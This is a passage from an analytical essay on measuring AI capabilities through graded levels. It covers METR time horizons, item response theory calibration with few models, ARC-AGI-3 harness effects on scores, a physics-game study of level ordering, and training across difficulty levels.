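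*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

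The update added much longer tasks, but their human completion times are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. For instance, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A horizon of a week therefore applies only to work whose success a program can check, and METR limits it further to software and related fields. The professionals also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire could do in 2 hours, not what someone who knows the code could do.

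### How well human time predicts a model's results

Human completion time is useful for grading AI tasks by difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better.

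Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well over the whole range of tasks, but hardly at all for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is about equally hard for a model. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again among longer tasks. Human time can also be a poor guide outside software. They cite METR's finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks and another team's similar result on a broad range of economically relevant work.

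Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 has a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of those tasks, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3 percent of the time. The 50 percent is mostly an average over tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't, so the horizon is a rather poor guide to whether it can do a particular 2-hour task.

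The human times are uncertain. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and for 29 percent of the tasks it used an expert's estimate because there were too few valid successes. It also leaves out the time spent by people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

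The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent (METR, 2026), although none of these models had changed.

The growth rate is more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, though the available data can't rule out error from stronger people having attempted the harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated abilities on an ordinary IRT scale, without converting them into human time, and after rescaling found almost the same curve as METR's. This supports the claim that models are improving steadily on these tasks more than it supports the particular number of hours.

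### Difficulty from other models' results

An evaluator can avoid the comparison with people by calibrating the difficulty of tasks on models. Calibrated tasks also allow adaptive testing, which requires fewer tasks per model.

Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al., 2025) uses many models' existing results to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It then picks questions to match its current estimate of the new model's ability, so a model early in its training gets easier questions than a finished one. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Hofmann et al. reported more valid and less noisy scores with a fiftieth of the questions.

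ATLAS, another adaptive method from 2025, needed only about 40 of the 5,608 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to estimate a model's ability with an average error of about 0.15. On the Rasch scale, an error of that size changes a 50 percent chance of success to 54 percent. This is accurate enough to rank a model roughly, but it can reverse the order of two models with similar ability. The calibration also showed that in several benchmarks 3 to 6 percent of questions had negative discrimination, meaning that better models failed them more often. A wrong answer key is a likely cause.

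Safety tests can also be shortened by about this much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated more than 5,000 questions on the results of 192 models, and could then predict scores using 1 to 3 percent of the questions.

Calibration also changes what a score means. *Position* (2025) points out that under the two-parameter model, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. For example, if two questions both have a difficulty of 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a model that answers only the first correctly gets an estimate of 0.86, and one that answers only the second correctly gets −0.86. This makes sense if the first question is the better measure of ability. But its discrimination is based on how well it separated the models in the calibration sample, and it may not separate new models.

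### Too few models

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such calibrations are. Psychometricians developed their standard tools for exams with many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks tend to have few models and thousands of questions, and the models' abilities often form clusters instead of a bell curve.

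Since nobody knows the true difficulty of a real question, Jiang and colleagues used simulations. They took realistic question parameters and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks and had a computer generate passes and failures under three common IRT models. They then checked how well four estimation methods supported conclusions about rankings, predicted performance and the questions themselves. The methods were:

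- Marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve, and looks for the question parameters that make the results most probable on average over that distribution.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many possible sets of abilities and question parameters, with better-fitting sets appearing more often. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each number is.
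- Variational inference, which replaces that spread with a simpler distribution that a computer can find faster.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, in which one network represents the takers and another the questions, and an IRT-style formula combines their outputs.

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question parameters when there were few models or when the abilities didn't follow a bell curve. An evaluator with thousands of questions and a few dozen models may therefore have no good method. Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to check the sample size and run diagnostics before relying on IRT for AI.

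The Rasch formula explains part of the problem. One model's attempt provides P(1 − P) units of information about the question, just as it does about the model. Even if an evaluator knew every model's ability exactly, the difficulty of one question would still have these standard errors:

| Number of models | All models exactly at the question's difficulty | All models three points above it |
|---|---|---|
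| 12 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With 12 models, the evaluator often couldn't tell which of two questions one point apart in difficulty was harder. A cluster of strong models makes this worse, because nearly all of them pass the easy questions, so their results reveal little about how easy each question is. Adding questions doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown difficulty.

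Some published calibrations use very few models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a pseudo-Siamese estimator to 41,871 questions but only 12 models. Between 0 and 12 models can pass each question, so a Rasch calibration, which uses only that count, could produce at most 13 different difficulties. A richer formula can also use which models passed, but it has to estimate more numbers for each question from the same 12 results.

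### Related models and new models

The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because many of the models are related. Developers fine-tune new models from old ones, train different models on much the same data, and release one model in several sizes. If a model fails a question because of a gap in its training data, related models will probably fail it too.

Survey statisticians have a formula for clustered samples. If *n* test takers come in groups of *m*, and results within a group correlate at *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent test takers. Sixty models from six families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 11 independent models. Doubling the size of each family, to 120 models in total, would still give the equivalent of only about 11. The evaluator needs more families, but few organisations train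 large models from scratch.

Related models can show similar patterns in their results. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed MMLU results for 6,544 model entries. On the questions about high-school government and politics, models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band, with a different relationship between estimated ability and average score. They add that asking one model the same question repeatedly can make its result more precise but doesn't add another independent test-taker.

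A new frontier model raises a different problem, because it is better than the models in the calibration sample. Suppose 50 models of similar ability all fail a question. Their chance of passing is then probably below 6 percent, which puts the question at least 2.75 points above them on the Rasch scale. It could be 3 points above them or 10. The hard questions, which are the most useful for measuring the new model, therefore have the least reliable difficulty estimates.

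The calibration may also be wrong about which questions are informative. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of the 270 questions on high-school mathematics had a discrimination of zero, so the estimated chance of success didn't rise with ability. In government and politics, 5 of 193 did. Most of the results came from an archived leaderboard of open models, many of which were probably close to guessing at mathematics. Models that can do mathematics might well differ on those 121 questions, but an adaptive test based on this calibration would never include them, because their estimated information is zero.

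Holding back some models to test a calibration doesn't fully solve this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on 75 percent of their models and tested on the remaining 25 percent. This is much better than testing on the models used for calibration, but the held-out models probably resemble those more than future models will. A stricter test would calibrate only on models released before a set date and predict the results of later ones.

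### Getting more information from each model

Takayama and Shimizu address the shortage of models by using more of the information in each answer. On a question with four options, one model may give the correct option a probability of 0.40 and choose it because the others are lower, while another gives it 0.99. Ordinary calibration counts both answers as passes. Fractional-response IRT instead fits the two-parameter formula to the probabilities themselves. It can also place models that have only pass/fail results on the same scale.

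In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with pass/fail results improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with pass/fail results. The simulations assume that both kinds of result have the same average and that probabilities are less noisy. Real data fit these assumptions less well. The researchers had both kinds of result for 22 models, from two leaderboards, and the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from the format, since pass/fail scoring counts a correct answer with a probability of 0.40 as a full pass. The prompts also differed.

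The method helps little with many of the models evaluators care most about, because some developers don't reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no simple probability for the correct option. The method also can't make related models independent of each other.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) provides a bank of 820 calibrated problems that other evaluators can reuse. Each problem took experts about 11 hours to write and check. One presents a letter dated 1955 and asks where the meeting it describes took place. The solver has to notice that the letterhead contains a ZIP code, although ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963.

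Patel and colleagues calibrated the problems on 53 configurations, usually a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. Five language models judged the answers and could give partial credit. Apart from random error, their formula is

*y* = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ

where *y* is the score after conversion to log-odds, *a* and *b* are the problem's discrimination and difficulty, and γ is the judge's leniency. For a judge of average leniency, γ is 0 and each problem implies an ability of *y*/*a* + *b*. The final estimate averages these with weights of *a*². If a problem with *a* = 1 implies an ability of 1.0 and a problem with *a* = 2 implies 0.5, the estimate is (1 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 0.6.

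Patel and colleagues released the parameters of 615 problems, so an evaluator can place a new model on the scale without rerunning the old ones, even if the new model attempts only some of the problems. The calculation leaves out problems without a usable answer. This is fair when the answer is missing because a server crashed, but if a model tends to run out of space on hard problems, leaving those out could overstate its ability.

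The ability estimates have confidence intervals of about ±0.05, but the formula treats the problem parameters as exactly known. Using a single judge instead of all five changes a model's estimate by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the intervals cover. The 53 configurations are also far from independent, since 35 of them are 11 models at different levels of reasoning effort. Averaging over five attempts and five judges makes each configuration's results more precise, but the sample of models is still small.

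GIM doesn't settle whether the same problems are hard for people and models, because its 246 human participants could use AI tools and their results reflect both the person and the tools. The 15 best participants reached an ability of 1.73, above every model working alone, while the average participant scored 0.13, near the middle of the models. Patel and colleagues treat the human study as a pilot, partly because people had only about 15 minutes per problem.

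### Rating what a task demands

Calibration on models can't produce a difficulty for a task that no model has tried. ADeLe, the method of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), uses the content of the task instead. It has 18 scales, most of them for things a task may require, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. One scale, Unguessability, covers how hard it is to get the right answer by guessing. A language model rates each task on every scale, from 0 to 5 and above, using written descriptions of the levels.

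A chemistry question might get a 4 for scientific knowledge and a 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle might get the reverse. The evaluator then measures how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. If the model succeeds about half the time at level 3 of a scale, its ability there is about 3. Each task and each model therefore has a profile of scores instead of a single number, which suits models with uneven abilities better than a single series of difficulty levels does.

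A program learns from a model's earlier results which combinations of demands the model can handle, then predicts whether the model will succeed on a new task. For the 15 models in the study, these predictions were better than those of programs that worked from the task's text, especially on new kinds of task and new benchmarks. Microsoft Research reported an accuracy of about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded, because if a model passes 80 percent of tasks, a program that always predicts success is right 80 percent of the time.

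ADeLe's ratings stay the same when new models appear, and a frontier model doesn't need related or earlier models in a calibration sample. Predicting its success still requires its results on other tasks, including some demanding enough that it sometimes fails. The ratings can also miss difficulties that the scales don't cover. If a model fails because it mistakes a task for a more familiar one, a rating of the knowledge and reasoning required may not reveal the problem.

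### Asking a language model to guess

The easiest way to rate a task's difficulty is to ask a language model. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a reading and writing test for college admission. Each question already had a label of easy, medium or hard in the test's own data, with fairly equal numbers at each level.

Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Mistaking an easy question for a hard one counts four times as much as mistaking it for a medium one. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the large models, with 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on 1,010 of the questions and their difficulty levels, scored 0.625 on a test set of 217, but the lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. With its default settings, GPT-4.1 chose the correct level out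 of three only 53.5 percent of the time.

More capable models were no better at estimating how hard questions are for people. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1 and tended to underestimate the difficulty of hard questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that as models become more able, most questions become easy for them. If so, models may get worse at grading tasks for people as they improve, at least without training on real results.

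When a model guesses how hard a task in an AI test is, it may be estimating the difficulty for people, for itself, or for some typical model in its training data, and these can differ by several levels. Asking for one of them explicitly would help, but the evaluator would still need results to check the guess. A guess is good enough for a first sorting of new tasks into levels. Once several unrelated models have tried the tasks, the evaluator can move any that are at the wrong level.

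## What changes as a learner or a model moves up the levels

Learners get better by playing, and they can often choose their path through the levels. In most tests, a model's weights, the numbers its training produced, stay the same from the first level to the last, and only its input text changes.

Both facts complicate the third assumption behind the inference from levels to capability, that the taker tested is the one the conclusion is about.

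### A physics game with and without gates

Kim and Shute (2015), in *The interplay of game elements with psychometric qualities, learning, and enjoyment*, tested the effects of a fixed order of levels. They used Physics Playground, a game where the player draws objects on the screen to bring a green ball to a red balloon. These objects fall, swing and push as real ones would, so the player can build ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards. The game uses no formulas and is meant to draw on an intuitive grasp of Newton's laws. A solution with very few objects, usually fewer than three, earns a gold badge worth two points. Any other solution earns a silver badge worth one point.

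Kim and Shute randomly assigned 102 undergraduates at an American university to two versions of the game, 52 to one with a fixed order and 50 to one with a free order. Both versions had the same 28 levels, listed in the same sequence. The fixed version divided them into five groups. Players had to solve the levels within a group in order, and had to solve a minimum number, such as four out of six, to open the next group. In the free version, players could move among all the levels. Everyone played for two and a half hours and took a 16-question physics test before and after.

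Removing the gates changed the players' paths surprisingly little. Players without gates mostly followed the listed order and began to jump between levels only when they reached the hard ones near the end.

The gates did seem to change what the players were trying to achieve. This table gives the correlation between each in-game result and the physics score after playing, with the score before playing held constant:

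| In-game result | Fixed order | Free order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of levels solved | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Number of silver badges | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| Number of gold badges | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The share of levels solved was about equally informative in both versions, but silver badges were evidence of physics understanding only in the fixed version. Kim and Shute think that players who faced gates cared mainly about unlocking the next level and accepted whatever badge they got, while the others looked for levels where they could earn gold. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the difference for silver badges was borderline (p = 0.05) and the other two differences were not significant.

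The fixed order also gave slightly more consistent measurements. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the parts of a test agree more, was 0.63 with the fixed order and 0.50 with the free one. Kim and Shute had expected a larger difference, and the similar paths may explain why they didn't find one.

Gold badges partly reflected experience with video games. Among students who started with equal physics scores, regular gamers earned more gold badges, with a correlation of 0.36 in the fixed version and 0.52 in the free one. Silver badges had no such correlation. In the free version, gold badges were the best evidence of physics understanding, but they also favoured gamers the most.

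### Where the designed order was wrong

The designers ordered the levels by their own difficulty index and by earlier results with the four devices. The order was broadly right, since the share of players who solved a level fell from 100 percent at level 1 to 19 percent at level 28. But 7 of the 27 levels after the first had a higher pass rate than the level before them.

The largest reversal came in the middle of the game, where the pass rate rose from 77 percent on level 13, a lever problem, to 93 percent on level 14, a pendulum problem. If both figures cover the same players, at least two thirds of those who failed level 13 solved level 14, and a test that ended at the first failure would not have recorded those successes.

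Only 17 of the 102 players finished all 28 levels, and some of the others probably ran out of time. This makes the pass rates near the end hard to interpret, because a late level can have a lower pass rate than an earlier one even if its puzzle is no harder.

### A game that teaches while it measures

Physics scores rose between the first and second tests across both versions, but the rise was significant in the free version and not in the fixed one. This is weak evidence that a free order teaches better, because the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). The free group also started lower, at 9.9 points against 10.8, which left it more room to improve.

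The gains were probably modest. Kim and Shute report effect sizes of 0.60 overall and 0.84 for the free version, but these figures match a formula for comparing two separate groups. The usual formula for one group tested twice gives about 0.30 and 0.42. No group took both tests without playing, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the type of question.

Any learning during play makes the measurement harder to interpret. Suppose practice on the early levels raises a player's ability from 0 to 0.5 on the Rasch scale. Her chance of passing a level with a difficulty of 1 then rises from 27 to 38 percent, so the level looks easier at the end of the game than it would have at the start. A single ability estimate for the whole session would fall between 0 and 0.5, which is too high for the start of the session and too low for the end.

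Whether skill on arrival or skill after the game matters more depends on the purpose. A hospital that certifies nurses wants to know what they can do after the game, while a school that uses a game to place new pupils wants to know what they could do on arrival. Skills can also fade, and Kim and Shute gave their second test straight after the game, so it doesn't show how much the students remembered a month later.

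### Four changes on the AI side

A learner who returns to a game next week is the same person, somewhat changed. Between two results that carry the name of the same AI system, or of the same family of systems, four different things may have changed:

| What changes | Do the weights change? | Rough counterpart for a learner |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory during a run | No | Remembering the earlier levels |
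| The harness or the reasoning setting | No | Being allowed notes or more time |
| Further training | Yes | Taking a course |
| Replacement by a new version | Yes | Sending a different pupil |

The comparison between learners and models is only approximate. A test harness can erase a model's reasoning between two questions, which no school can do to a pupil, and on ARC-AGI-3 this made a very large difference to the scores.

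### Memory during a run

Since ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, a model has to work out the rules and remember them from one level to the next. The models of early 2026 were bad at this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two. In the game ar25, it completed level 1 with a correct idea of how the objects mirrored each other. On level 2 it discovered the new rule, but then turned to rules that didn't exist.

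The harness may have caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

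OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. In one game with six levels, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI estimates from the records of human play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

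Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes an earlier ARC Prize finding that Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but failed later, in planning, as the chains of inference got longer. A player who forgot every plan after each move would fail in much the same way. The harness therefore probably caused some of what looked like weak planning, although 38.3 percent still leaves many failures to explain.

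### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes they select. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These scores are for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test:

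| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered far more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Its best run cost about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

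Within the Provider Adapter, the setting made little difference to the scores. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that each score comes from a single run, so the gap between 98.0 and 99.9 percent may be chance. The widely quoted 99.9 percent is also the best of six runs, but the scores are so close that choosing the highest can't have raised the figure by much.

The first two rows of the table are odd. With reasoning set to "none", the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. If "none" means that Astra produced no private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so most of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game. In the Standard harness, a little reasoning did worse than none, perhaps because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps. With only one run per setting,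 this is a guess.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which a model can write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. The later levels therefore tested Astra together with programs that had not existed at level 1. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because its human players had no such help.

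### Which harness measures the model

OpenAI presents the two settings as the normal way to run its models. It trains them to use their earlier reasoning, and it retains that reasoning in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In OpenAI's view, then, the official harness tested Sol under conditions that few users would encounter.

The main argument for the Standard harness is that it makes models easier to compare. If every developer uses its own memory features, a difference between two scores may come from those features rather than the models. ARC Prize adds that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, arguing that the 99.9 percent score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model.

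TNW's distinction is less clear-cut than it sounds because, as TNW also notes, any developer can switch on the features in question. Its objection to how the figures spread is stronger. Many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a huge improvement in less than two months.

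Another comparison, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, used different games for each model. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so the public games seem to have been easier for it. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, while its paper on the test describes them as the easier one. Whichever set is harder, the comparison doesn't establish which model was better.

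François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a reasonable dividing line in his reply to OpenAI. He rejects harnesses built to solve this test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to all users. He admits this creates a "potential parity issue" between developers, but thinks it is acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with separate labels.

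The Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison with people. Under its policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same testing procedure for humans and AI. The people who set the baseline kept their thoughts from one move to the next without being asked to rely on brief notes, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move matches their situation poorly.

No harness measures the weights alone, because weights can't play a game without software to show them the screen and pass on their moves. The right choice of harness depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. A low score in a restrictive harness is weak evidence that a model can't do something. Sol, for example, exceeded its score of 7.8 percent within three weeks, with no change to the model. But the Standard harness is better for comparing models without their developers' memory features.

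The two harnesses can rank models differently. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the Standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the Standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

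| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but slightly behind in the Provider Adapter. The 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions only these two harnesses, so a score that far above 79 percent presumably belongs to the Provider Adapter. *Results* also gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 percent, again without naming the harness, and it is best to leave this figure out of any ranking until someone confirms how ARC Prize obtained it.

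Harnesses from outside ARC Prize have had effects just as large. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games without changing any weights. They combined Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program. They ran the weaker model first, repeated games that scored below 80 with the stronger one, and kept the better score for each game. The result therefore reflects the combination of two models, a harness and a rule for second attempts.

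### Sudden understanding and gradual learning

With maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on games it could solve. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern in leading models, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

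ARC Prize's test procedure could exaggerate this pattern. The comparison includes only completed levels, and the cutoff is five times the human median, so a model that understood a game slowly and needed eight times as many moves as a person could never appear in the data. This doesn't explain why Astra needed only half as many moves as people, but it makes the absence of slow successes less surprising.

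GPT-5.6 Sol fits the pattern less well, since it often understood the mechanics and still failed. Perhaps understanding leads to efficient play only if the model can also retain its plans, as Astra could in the Provider Adapter.

People may learn less gradually than they seem to, because gradual improvement in a group can hide sudden improvement in its members. If ten pupils each go from always failing a kind of problem to always solving it, each on a different day, the class average rises in ten small steps. Scores rose in the Physics Playground study, but two tests can't show whether they rose gradually or suddenly. Some human results in ARC-AGI-3 also look binary. In cd82, for example, everyone who got past level 3 finished.

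Sudden understanding, in people or models, can reduce how much an evaluator learns from a series of levels. The Rasch calculations add up the information from each level on the assumption that, for a taker of a given ability, the results are independent. If understanding the mechanics at level 3 practically guarantees success on levels 4 to 6, passing those levels adds little information beyond the pass at level 3. An evaluator would then learn more from six different games than from six levels of one game.

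### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Serious games assume that practice on easy levels helps with hard ones. Whether training on easy tasks also helps a language model with hard ones matters for staged testing, because a developer may train a model on tasks like those in the lower levels. Higher scores on those levels are then a sign of progress on the harder levels only if the gains carry over.

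Earlier research gave conflicting answers about how the difficulty of training data affects performance. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Other studies found that hard data worked best, or that models did best on tasks as difficult as those they had trained on. These studies mostly relied on human judgements of difficulty and divided the tasks into only two or three levels.

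Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer scale based on models' results. They took six sets of questions on mathematics, science and reasoning, and used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of every question from the existing results of more than 4,000 models on each set. They then divided each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with those of the same model before the extra training.

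The gains were usually largest on groups of questions close in difficulty to the training questions and shrank as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult multiple-choice exam, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but performance fell quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on the easy ones than models without extra training.

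The pattern varied between question sets. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, training had almost no effect at any level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gains carried over moderately well in one family of models and hardly at all in another.

The experiment is limited evidence about training in general. The groups were small, with about 76 questions each in the smallest set and 117 in ARC. Where so little training taught a model nothing, there was no gain to carry over to other levels. Kordi and colleagues also did not test a model on the group it had trained on, and they kept no separate questions of the same difficulty for testing. They therefore could not directly compare the gain at the trained level with the gains at other levels.

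The models were much smaller than frontier models and learned by imitating worked answers. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for success. Kordi and colleagues cite two studies of reinforcement learning, one of which favoured easy tasks and the other the hardest. It is therefore uncertain whether Kordi and colleagues' own result holds for the models evaluators care most about.

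Still, given the study's findings, a developer who trains a model to do better on hard problems can't assume that its earlier results on easy ones hold. An evaluator should repeat the low levels along with the high ones after further training. A teacher has less reason to worry that a course in algebra will make a pupil worse at addition.

### New versions and familiar names

A new version of a model counts as a new test taker, even if its name barely changes. In ARC Prize's list of results, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.3 percent in July, Grok 4.6 scored 2.1 percent in August, and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1 percent in September. Two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose names differ only by a date code, scored 3.3 percent in September and 5.8 percent in October. The list doesn't name the harnesses, so some of these changes could come from the setup.

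A model's score can rise because the model is more capable or because the test settings changed. In July, Opus 5 raised the official record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. In the same month, OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games by a similar amount just by changing two settings. A safety team should react differently to these two events, because the first means that a more capable model exists, while the second means that an existing model was more capable than its test results had suggested, possibly for as long as people had been using it.

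A useful result therefore has to identify the whole test taker. For a model, this means the exact version, the harness with its tools, the reasoning effort, and any notes or programs the model had at the start. The notes matter because they can carry learning from one run to the next. When the agent that played Slay the Spire 2 could update its notes, it was in effect a different test taker on its fifth run than on its first, although its weights were the same.

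Even careful readers can lose track of these details. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6 percent in the draft for journalists and 99.99 percent in the published version. The draft figure matches the run with maximum reasoning effort, and the published figure is close to the run with high effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Looking for a model's best settings is a legitimate way to find out what it can do, but it becomes misleading when the developer reports the best result without the settings or compares it with a rival's result from an ordinary run.

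## Passing or failing a level without showing the skill

A pass is evidence of a skill only if the skill produced it, even when a report names the exact model and all its settings. The fourth assumption behind inferring capability from levels is therefore that passes come from the skill and failures from its absence. Both learners and models sometimes pass without using the skill or fail despite having it, and education researchers have studied how this happens in learners for more than twenty years.

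### Students who game the system

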